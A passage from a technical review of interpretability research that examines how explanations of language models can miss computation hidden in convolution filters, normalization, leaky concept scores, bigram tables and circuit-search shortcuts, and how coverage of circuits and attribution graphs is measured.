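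Researchers averaged the filtered activations at the position just after each name over 50 to 100 sentences. They then subtracted one name's average from an activation and added another's. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. The same edit to the state at the name's own position would have missed the information.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open what the shift is for, and it doesn't obviously pair a key with a value here. They also found that the weight for the token three places back was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, so the filter covered fewer tokens than intended.

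### Current hybrid models

Many recent language models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Qwen3.5, for example, alternates full attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet layers keep recent filter inputs as well as a recurrent state, and that the filter affects what the layer reads from and writes to that state. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) describes the same kind of filter in Kimi's linear-attention layers, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses one in its hybrid version. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026), removing the filters from 300-million-parameter Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models made their predictions worse.

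Not every hybrid needs them. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) leaves them out, because adding them after the original training brought no gain in an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one failed to converge. In *Mamba-3* (2026), Lahoti, Li and colleagues also drop the separate filter. They change the state update to include the previous token:

$$h_t=\alpha_th_{t-1}+\beta_tB_{t-1}x_{t-1}+\gamma_tB_tx_t$$

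The middle term acts as a convolution of width 2. Together with added bias terms, it replaces the filter without loss of quality. But it stores the previous token under that token's own address, so it would not solve the three-token example by itself. An auditor who searched Mamba-3 only for a module labeled "convolution" would miss this term.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the Mamba findings in hybrids. The researchers trained hybrids of 79 million and 318 million parameters on web text, with three DeltaNet layers before each attention layer. In these models, the recurrent layers carry the key to the value's position, and the next attention layer finds the value by looking for that key. After training, the researchers removed the filters' access to earlier tokens around the value and changed nothing else. The correct answer's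 logit lead over a competing answer fell to about zero in both models, from 2.54 in the smaller one and 2.22 in the larger one. Removing access only for the filter that produces queries reduced the lead almost as much, while removing it only for the filter that produces values had little effect.

This is stronger evidence of use than retraining without a filter, although it comes from one trained model of each size. Cheng, Xu and colleagues also tested the released Qwen3.5-4B. They disrupted a recurrent layer's output at the value's position, then restored the original key in the next attention layer, which recovered 98.3% of the lost lead. This confirms the route from recurrent layer to attention layer in a current model, but it does not show how much the filter contributes and how much the recurrent state does.

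The route can also change with little change in accuracy. In a small artificial model, the same researchers made the recurrent state hold information longer and contribute more to the output. Recall accuracy was 93.0% with the weakest state and 97.7% with the strongest. But the model relied on carrying the key to the value's position when the state was weakest, and read the answer directly from the state when it was strongest.

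### Position without position encodings

Attention has no filter that singles out the previous token. An attention score depends on the two vectors it compares, so models need a separate position signal. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position at the input. Sinusoidal encodings add fixed vectors instead, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Rotary encodings, common in current models, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

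Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained transformers from scratch without any positional encodings. The table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The first two columns are for models that predict the next token, with 247 million parameters trained on WikiText-103 in the first and 1.3 billion trained on The Pile in the second. The last column is for a model that fills in masked words.

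| Position encoding | WikiText-103 | The Pile | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 20.42 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The next-token models did almost as well without position encodings as with learned ones. To test whether the models without encodings had recovered position some other way, the researchers trained a small classifier on each layer's activations to predict a token's position. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model without encodings, the classifier did no better than chance at the first layer. Within four layers it could estimate position, and by the middle of the model it did about as well as on the model with learned encodings.

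To test whether the model uses this position information, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measured the model's loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on word order, but it may not use the absolute positions that the classifier recovered.

This information probably comes from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the first token carries the number 1 and all others carry 0. A head that attends equally to every visible token outputs their average, which is 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and $1/t$ at position $t$. Later layers can compute position from this number. The differences between neighboring positions shrink as the text goes on, which would fit the finding that the classifier was less accurate at later positions. This is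 only one possible mechanism. Haviv and colleagues conjecture more generally that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens came before.

Results from the masked-word model support the conjecture. This model has no causal mask, so the same head would output the same average at every position, and the model failed almost completely without position encodings.

These experiments meet the test for displaced computation because they compare models with and without the encodings and show that the layers partly compensate for missing ones. Attention heads can work out position from the mask, even though it has no parameters and only restricts what the model can see. However, ALiBi still performed better than no encoding, and its advantage grew from 0.33 to 0.81 points of perplexity as text length increased from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

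Small transformers can fail without position encodings. Arora and colleagues had accidentally given position encodings to all their models, and removing the encodings cut the transformer's accuracy on associative recall from 100% to 5.62%. Its failure to compensate may be because it had only two layers, while position emerged over four layers in the larger model.

### Relevance assigned to position

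Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains an output by dividing its logit among the parts of the input. It works backward through the model, dividing each layer's relevance among the values that fed into that layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's conservation rule, which requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the logit.

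Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier versions for transformers ignored position encodings. When a model adds a position vector $P$ to a token embedding $E$, their rule gives position its share of the relevance $R(z)$ of the sum $z$:

$$R(P)=\frac{P}{P+E+\epsilon}\,R(z)$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If one entry of $E$ is 3, the matching entry of $P$ is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 0.8, the token gets 0.6 and its position gets 0.2. A method that reports only the token's share loses a quarter of the relevance in this example, so the total no longer matches the logit. An audit can check for this shortfall. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position accounted for 9% to 22% of all relevance.

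An artificial two-token model shows how standard LRP can lose all relevance. The model's attention depends only on the distance between tokens, and its value vectors come from a fixed bias, so its output depends on position and not on what the tokens are. Standard LRP sends relevance back through the query, key and value weights, which are all zero, so both tokens get a relevance of zero.

Bakish and colleagues compared the new explanations with the older ones by removing or adding parts of the input in order of relevance and tracking the model's output. On movie reviews, including position reduced the error measure for LLaMA-2 7B from 7.63 to 6.52, or 14.5%. On multiple-choice questions, it reduced the error measure for LLaMA-3 8B by about 8%. The 51% reduction the paper reports for Tiny-LLaMA comes from a version that uses only position relevance. The full method reduced the error by 39%,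 and on another test of the same model it did slightly worse than the older method.

Keeping position relevance may not explain all of the gain in the LLaMA models. These models use rotary encodings. In each layer, the method assigns position half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, then it adds up the positive amounts across layers. The total captures which tokens mattered to attention in general, as well as where they were. When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate treatment of each layer, the LLaMA-2 explanations did worse than the older method's on three of four measures. The DeiT results are easier to interpret because position enters as a separate vector at the input. The new method was better at identifying image regions that DeiT could do without, by an average of 4 points across the three model sizes. It did worse than the older method in half the comparisons at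 identifying the regions the model needed most.

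## Do designs meant to be readable push computation into the parts left free?

Researchers can design a network to be easier to read instead of analyzing an ordinary one. They might limit how its neurons activate or how many connections it has, but these limits could push computation into the parts left unrestricted.

### SoLU and its LayerNorm

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced an activation function designed to discourage this spreading.

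Transformers often use an activation function called GELU, which is close to $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and acts on each neuron separately. The team replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer, which turns the layer's values into positive weights that add up to one. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x),\qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=\frac{x_i\,e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

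A large activation in one neuron now reduces the output of the others in its layer. An input concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged as (3.8, 0, 0, 0). An input spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature spread over several neurons therefore loses much more of its strength than a feature with its own neuron.

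In early experiments, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The team then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, hoping to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this change, models at every size up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

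The LayerNorm may have done this partly by undoing the SoLU. Take (1, −1, 1, −1), a pattern spread evenly over four neurons. The softmax weights are 0.44 for each 1 and 0.06 for each −1, so

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(1,-1,1,-1)\approx(0.44,\,-0.06,\,0.44,\,-0.06).$$

This vector has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so a LayerNorm with a gain of 1 and no bias returns

$$\Big(\frac{0.44-0.19}{0.25},\;\frac{-0.06-0.19}{0.25},\;\ldots\Big)=(1,-1,1,-1)$$

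The original pattern is back at full strength. Before the LayerNorm, the vector for the concentrated input was six times as long as this one. After it, both have length 2. (The recovery depends on the entries differing from each other. LayerNorm would turn the shrunken (1, 1, 1, 1) into zeros, because it subtracts the mean.)

The softmax denominator has no effect on the LayerNorm's output for any input. Write $v_i=x_ie^{x_i}$ for the numerators and $Z$ for the denominator, so that $\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=v/Z$. Normalization cancels any such common factor:

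$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\frac vZ\Big)=\frac{v/Z-\mu(v)/Z}{\sigma(v)/Z}=\frac{v-\mu(v)}{\sigma(v)}=\mathrm{LN}(v),$$

apart from the tiny constant ε. The learned gains and biases come afterwards and don't change this. The team could have trained the same model with $xe^x$ and no softmax at all. That function still favors large values over small ones, so the LayerNorm doesn't undo everything. But the denominator changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, and those are the ones the team interpreted.

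### Rating the neurons

To measure the gain in interpretability, some of the authors rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it and, after a minute or two, decided whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model, 33% and 42% passed. With 60 neurons rated from each model, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

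Of the 660 neurons, 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function. That model scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the LayerNorm alone may account for some of the improvement.

The raters saw only strong activations, but the features that the LayerNorm recovers would appear in weak ones. A neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may respond to other things when weakly active, especially in a model designed to make strong activations readable. The team later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating.

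The original study did examine weak activations. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, and the team warns that this could have biased the result, although they thought the effect was striking enough to be real.

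The performance results are solid. SoLU alone made the models worse, and adding LayerNorm restored the lost performance. The claim that LayerNorm did this by letting spread-out features through is an inference. LayerNorm also makes networks easier to train, which is why the team added it. Elhage and colleagues call their own evidence for superposition circumstantial. They could have tested the explanation by checking whether weak activations are just as mixed in the model with LayerNorm but without SoLU. If they were, SoLU could not have caused the mixing.

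Even if the explanation is right, the MLP weights compute the hidden features, and the LayerNorm only makes their small activations large enough to matter, much as entropy neurons depend on the final normalization to change the model's confidence. An analyst could therefore examine every neuron before the LayerNorm, find the strong activations readable, and wrongly conclude that they understood the layer.

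### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models impose a stricter limit. They first predict a set of concepts that people have chosen and labeled, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predict the final label from those concepts alone, so the concepts should explain the decision. Leakage occurs when the concept predictions carry useful information that the concepts do not contain.

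The usual route is the exact value of a concept score. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that continuous scores, such as probabilities, can give the label predictor information about other concepts or about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates this with two concepts and a label that is 1 if either concept is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives these scores to the first concept:

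| First concept | Second concept | Label | Score for first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.4 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.9 |
| present | present | 1 | 0.9 |

Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. But the label is 1 exactly when the score is above 0.25, so the model can ignore the second concept.

One can measure the leak as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the four cases are equally likely, the label $Y$ has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true first concept $C_1$ leaves the label undecided half the time, while the score $\hat C_1$ settles it completely:

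$$I(C_1;Y)=0.81-\tfrac12=0.31,\qquad I(\hat C_1;Y)=0.81$$

The score leaks half a bit of information about the label and half a bit about the second concept, even though the true first concept contains no information about the second.

Whether training produces such scores depends on how closely they have to match the concept labels. In the two-concept experiment, a model trained with full weight on concept accuracy already showed some of this extra structure. When the weight was a hundred times smaller, the first concept's score strongly predicted both the label and the second concept. Both models had the same bottleneck, but more information leaked when the scores had more freedom. This is more direct evidence than the SoLU study provides, because the researchers varied how much freedom the scores had and measured what the free part carried.

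Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict that the person is male. To detect leakage, the researchers start with the concepts least related to the label. They train one simple classifier to predict the label from the true values of these concepts, and another to predict it from the model's predicted values. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values must contain information about the label that the true values lack.

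Another test scrambles the concepts and checks whether accuracy falls to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to two designs. The final step of the first, LF-CBM, reads class information from continuous concept activations, and the model leaks strongly. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, so a concept layer doesn't have to leak. A simpler precaution, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it. Rounding would remove the leak in the table. A model could still encode the label by predicting a concept wrongly, but that would lower its concept accuracy, which is easy to check.

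Designers can also give the label predictor a side channel, an open route around the concepts. This makes sense when the chosen concepts are not enough to determine the label, and it should reduce the pressure to hide information in the scores. What passes through the channel is assigned computation. The concepts then explain only part of the decision, and designers have to switch off the channel to find out how much.

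A test that looks only at the concept scores would miss such a route. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and the two leakiest designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002. The reason is that ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it has no need to leak. (These figures come from a single training run of each design.)

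### Weight-sparse transformers and their bigram table

SoLU and concept bottlenecks restrict activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which should make the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

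To extract circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An automatic search then removed as many nodes as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, replacing each removed node with its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. When sparse and dense models had the same overall language-modeling loss, the circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections.

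The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The team predicted that a long enough list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. The prediction is better evidence for the circuit than the circuit's low loss, because it held in the unpruned model.

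An appendix describes a dense bigram table that the model uses alongside its sparse weights. The table has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible next one, and the model adds the current token's row directly to the logits. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, none of which has to be zero. The team added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorize which tokens often follow each other, and it lowered the loss.

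This is assigned computation, and the table is much easier to read than an equally large MLP layer. Gao and colleagues describe its entries as the log probabilities of token pairs. But the table is trained together with the rest of the model, so its entries need not equal those probabilities and can also correct for the sparse layers' errors. Showing that sparsity pushed extra work into the table would require training dense and sparse models with the same table and comparing how much worse each performs without it.

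The search cannot remove nodes from the table, so the table apparently runs in full in every circuit without counting toward the circuit's size. In the quotation-mark task, the table cannot determine the right answer, because its output depends only on the last token and the two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening mark. But it can make one answer more likely than the other in both versions, so the circuit may not have to supply that baseline itself.

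### Small circuits that rely on normalization

The main dispute about these models is about the search for circuits. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori also found several signs that the circuits misrepresent the models they come from.

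In one task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she" according to the name. Drori also ran the search on a nonsense version, where the correct continuation was "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Nothing in training would have taught the full model this nonsense rule, so the search had assembled a circuit for it from parts that do other things.

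In a circuit for the real task, the attention head that focuses on the name in the full model paid equal attention to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only channels that respond to names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

Drori also tested the circuits on new prompts. In a simplified name-completion task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. He ran the search only on prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only this shortcut. These circuits failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model got 81% of such prompts right.

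Part of the problem comes from the final normalization. Return to the residual stream with four entries, in which the first entry after RMSNorm is the logit for the correct token. Suppose the full model's final vector is (2, 0, 0, 6), and the search removes everything except a quarter of what went into the first entry:

$$(2,0,0,6):\quad r=\sqrt{\tfrac{40}{4}}=3.16,\qquad \text{logit}=\frac{2}{3.16}=0.63$$

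$$(0.5,0,0,0):\quad r=\sqrt{\tfrac{0.25}{4}}=0.25,\qquad \text{logit}=\frac{0.5}{0.25}=2$$

The circuit writes a quarter as much but gets three times the logit, because removing the other nodes also removed most of the length that RMSNorm divides by. With the scale frozen at the full model's 3.16, the logit is only 0.16. Drori froze the scales this way, and the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In attribution, freezing the scale hides part of the computation, but here it stops the search from using the scale to make up for missing nodes. Freezing made the circuits from the larger of two sparse models generalize better, but it made those from the smaller one generalize worse.

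This comparison meets the test for displaced computation, but the displacement is in the explanation, not in the trained model. The search had to use few nodes, and it moved computation into the normalization scale, which didn't count as a node. Gao and colleagues' search has another uncounted part, a scale and a shift that they fit to the final logits after removing nodes. They write that it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

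Drori limits his conclusion to the search and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. His search also differed from the original in an important way, by replacing removed nodes with zeros instead of averages. He chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have given more faithful ones. One commenter praised his evidence that nodes change their behavior, but reported that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Another had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of networks, and suggested letting an adversary choose which removed nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit couldn't depend on removing exactly the right combination.

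Gao and colleagues had themselves written that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on other inputs. The circuits did much worse on this test than when those nodes were set to their average values. But removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the nodes matter even where the account of them is wrong. Readable replacements for MLP layers raise the same concern, since the Transformer Circuits Thread gives toy examples in which a replacement reaches the right output by a different mechanism from the original layer's.

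Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid the circuit search in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed single nonzero MLP weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. The rule held up for 15% of the weights in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in his dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights more readable, even if the circuit search is unreliable. But the rules predict only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most of the nonzero weights have no rule that held up.

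### Pruning after training

Removing weights from a trained network takes much less compute than training a sparse one. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether removing weights makes vision transformers easier to understand. He removed 70% or 90% of the weights of an image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes.

After pruning, the remaining weights formed more separate groups. Compared with the original model, the circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. The average circuit used a slightly larger share of the nodes, 15.6 to 15.9% in the pruned models compared with 15.0% in the original. Retraining without pruning also increased this share, but by less.

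To make the comparison fair, Zhang had to deal with the same normalization problem as Drori. He replaced removed nodes with averages, as Gao and colleagues had, and didn't allow any LayerNorm to divide by less than it did in the full model. Without this limit, the circuits of the original model and of the 70% pruned models reproduced their models' decisions much less well, while those of the 90% pruned models hardly changed. This could have made the most heavily pruned models look simpler than they were. Drori's normalization problem therefore also occurs when removed nodes are replaced with averages rather than zeros.

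These results are only weak evidence that pruning redistributes computation. The circuits spread over slightly more nodes, but all of those nodes belong to the attention layers, the MLP layers or the normalization steps that feed them. The study doesn't test whether pruned models rely more on side components. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organize the computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized.

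Pruning can also change what a circuit does without removing any part of it. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) pruned 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons and left the 26 attention heads of the name-completion circuit in place. The heads that normally promote the right name now worked against it, and the model preferred the right name in only 17.7% of cases. A diagram of the heads alone would not have shown this change. The heads had depended on the MLPs all along, so this is not displacement. The result helps answer a question Wang and colleagues left open by showing that the MLPs can determine whether the heads' output favors the right name or the wrong one.

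### When displacement is likely

Restricting one part of a network may push computation into other parts, because a network that can't do something useful in one place must either do it elsewhere or perform worse. SoLU alone made models worse, but adding an unrestricted LayerNorm after it restored their performance. Gao and colleagues instead accept a large loss of efficiency. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so there is less reason to suspect that the lost ability has moved somewhere unseen.

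The argument applies only if the unrestricted part can carry what the restriction removed and training rewards using it. Both conditions hold for concept scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, and researchers have measured that leakage directly. They don't hold for every design, as the concept model without detectable leakage shows. In language models, the SoLU study is still the best candidate for an example, but nobody has confirmed its explanation. The evidence therefore supports a few cases and a plausible condition for finding more, but not a general rule. A readable design deserves the most suspicion when its performance drops and then recovers after someone adds an unrestricted part.

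## How much of the computation do current explanations account for?

Drori found that circuits from weight-sparse models could reach their target loss in a different way than the full models did. Matching a model's output therefore doesn't show an explanation's coverage, which is the share of the computation behind a behavior that the explanation accounts for. Researchers have several ways to measure coverage, but most hold part of the system fixed and can't measure what happens there.

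### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria when they published their name-completion circuit. All three use the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when only the heads in circuit $C$ run normally and averages replace the output of every other head. The criteria are

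$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad |F(M)-F(C)|\ \text{is small}$$

$$\text{completeness:}\quad |F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

$$\text{minimality:}\quad |F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large for some } K,\ \text{for each head } v\in C$$

Here $K$ is a set of heads that the researchers also switch off. A faithful circuit performs like the model. A complete circuit still performs like the model when the same heads are switched off in both. In a minimal circuit, every head matters in at least one case.

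Completeness is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, and either one alone produces a logit difference of 3. A circuit that includes only one of them also produces 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But if we switch off that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 3. The incompleteness score is the difference between them, 3, which shows that the circuit is missing a mechanism.

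The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of it. Each head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to test because there are too many sets $K$ to try them all. The team instead tried random sets, whole groups of similar heads, and sets found by searching for the worst possible score. The random sets and the groups gave small scores, but the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

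A smaller circuit matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1. It left out the backup heads, which copy the right name when the main copying heads are off, and the heads that make the right name less likely. The backup heads matter a great deal to the model's robustness, since switching off all the main copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Anyone comparing the two circuits by faithfulness alone would choose the smaller one, even though it lacks the backup heads.

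*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes redundancy in terms of logic gates. Researchers can corrupt one part during a normal run, which the paper calls noising, or restore one part during a corrupted run, which it calls denoising. The two tests give different results depending on how two parts combine:

| How the parts combine | Corrupt one part | Restore one part |
|---|---|---|
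| AND (both needed) | Output lost | Output still missing |
| OR (either is enough) | Output unchanged | Output restored |
| ADDER (effects add up) | Partly lost | Partly restored |

The paper searches both by corrupting parts and by restoring them, because corrupting alone will miss parts that combine as an OR, and restoring alone will miss parts that combine as an AND.

### What averaging leaves running

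The MLPs, normalization steps and embeddings run in every term of Wang and colleagues' formulas, so they contribute to the circuit's performance as well as the full model's. A set of heads could therefore satisfy all three criteria perfectly even if the MLPs did most of the computation.

Heads outside the circuit also help it by supplying whatever their averages keep constant. Take a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+k-2)$, where a head in the circuit supplies the signal $s=1$ and a head outside it always supplies $k=2$. The results are

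$$\text{full model: } \mathrm{ReLU}(1+2-2)=1$$

$$\text{outside head averaged: } \mathrm{ReLU}(1+2-2)=1$$

$$\text{outside head set to zero: } \mathrm{ReLU}(1+0-2)=0$$

The omitted head always outputs 2, so replacing its output with its average, or with its output from another prompt, changes nothing. The circuit therefore passes, although the neuron cannot fire without that head. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes the general point that leaving out a constant, nonzero part of a model can give a very good faithfulness score under these replacements and a very bad one when that part is set to zero.

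Neither result is simply correct. On these prompts, the outside head works like a built-in bias, so an analyst could reasonably leave it out of a diagram of what varies. But if the head supplied 0 on other kinds of prompts, the neuron would stop firing, and an analyst couldn't predict that from the diagram.

The choice of reference prompts determines what constant information the circuit still receives from other heads. In the name-completion sentences, one name always occurs twice. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names, so the averages wouldn't carry the information that a name had been repeated. They averaged only over sentences built from the same template, which preserved information about the grammar. Their faithfulness score therefore measures how well the circuit finds the right name when other heads still supply the grammatical information.

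Coverage also depends on which part of the output is being explained. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. They found that a small subgraph, made up mostly of early-layer nodes, could reproduce the head of the output distribution, which contains the most likely tokens. A small circuit may therefore explain a model's top answer but leave out much of what determines the probabilities of other tokens.

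### Building an attribution graph

Wang and colleagues explained how a model performs one task in terms of whole attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph explains the model's computation on a single prompt in terms of features, which are much smaller units than attention heads.

First, they train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature of the transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

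$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes active features, so that only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%.

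Next, they run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization scales, which they then hold constant. They also record the error $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ at every layer and token and add it back as a fixed vector. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly. That match holds for any transcoder, however bad, because the error terms supply whatever is missing. The 50% match that the team measured without error terms is more informative. (They had selected prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions.)

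With these parts frozen, the input $h_t$ to each feature before its threshold is a plain sum:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Each edge in the graph is one term in the sum that makes up a feature's input, and equals the source's activation times a fixed weight. If a feature receives 3 from an earlier feature, 1 from a word's embedding and 1 from an error node, its total input is 5, and the fifth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

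The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the team removes nodes with little influence on the output. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to one, which gives a matrix $A$. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence of each node on every other:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behavior explained.

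Finally, researchers label the remaining features, group similar ones and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, which is consistent with the last-digit path adding 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest, so the explanation is only approximately right.

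### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from sources other than error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt.

Suppose the output of a graph gets 80% of its input from features and 20% from error nodes, and those features get 80% of their input from the prompt and 20% from error nodes. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80% of every node's input is explained. The replacement score is only $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. Each further step with the same split multiplies the replacement score by 0.8 again, while the completeness score stays at 0.8.

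For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model continues with "telephone", the team reports these scores after pruning:

| Replacement for the MLPs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

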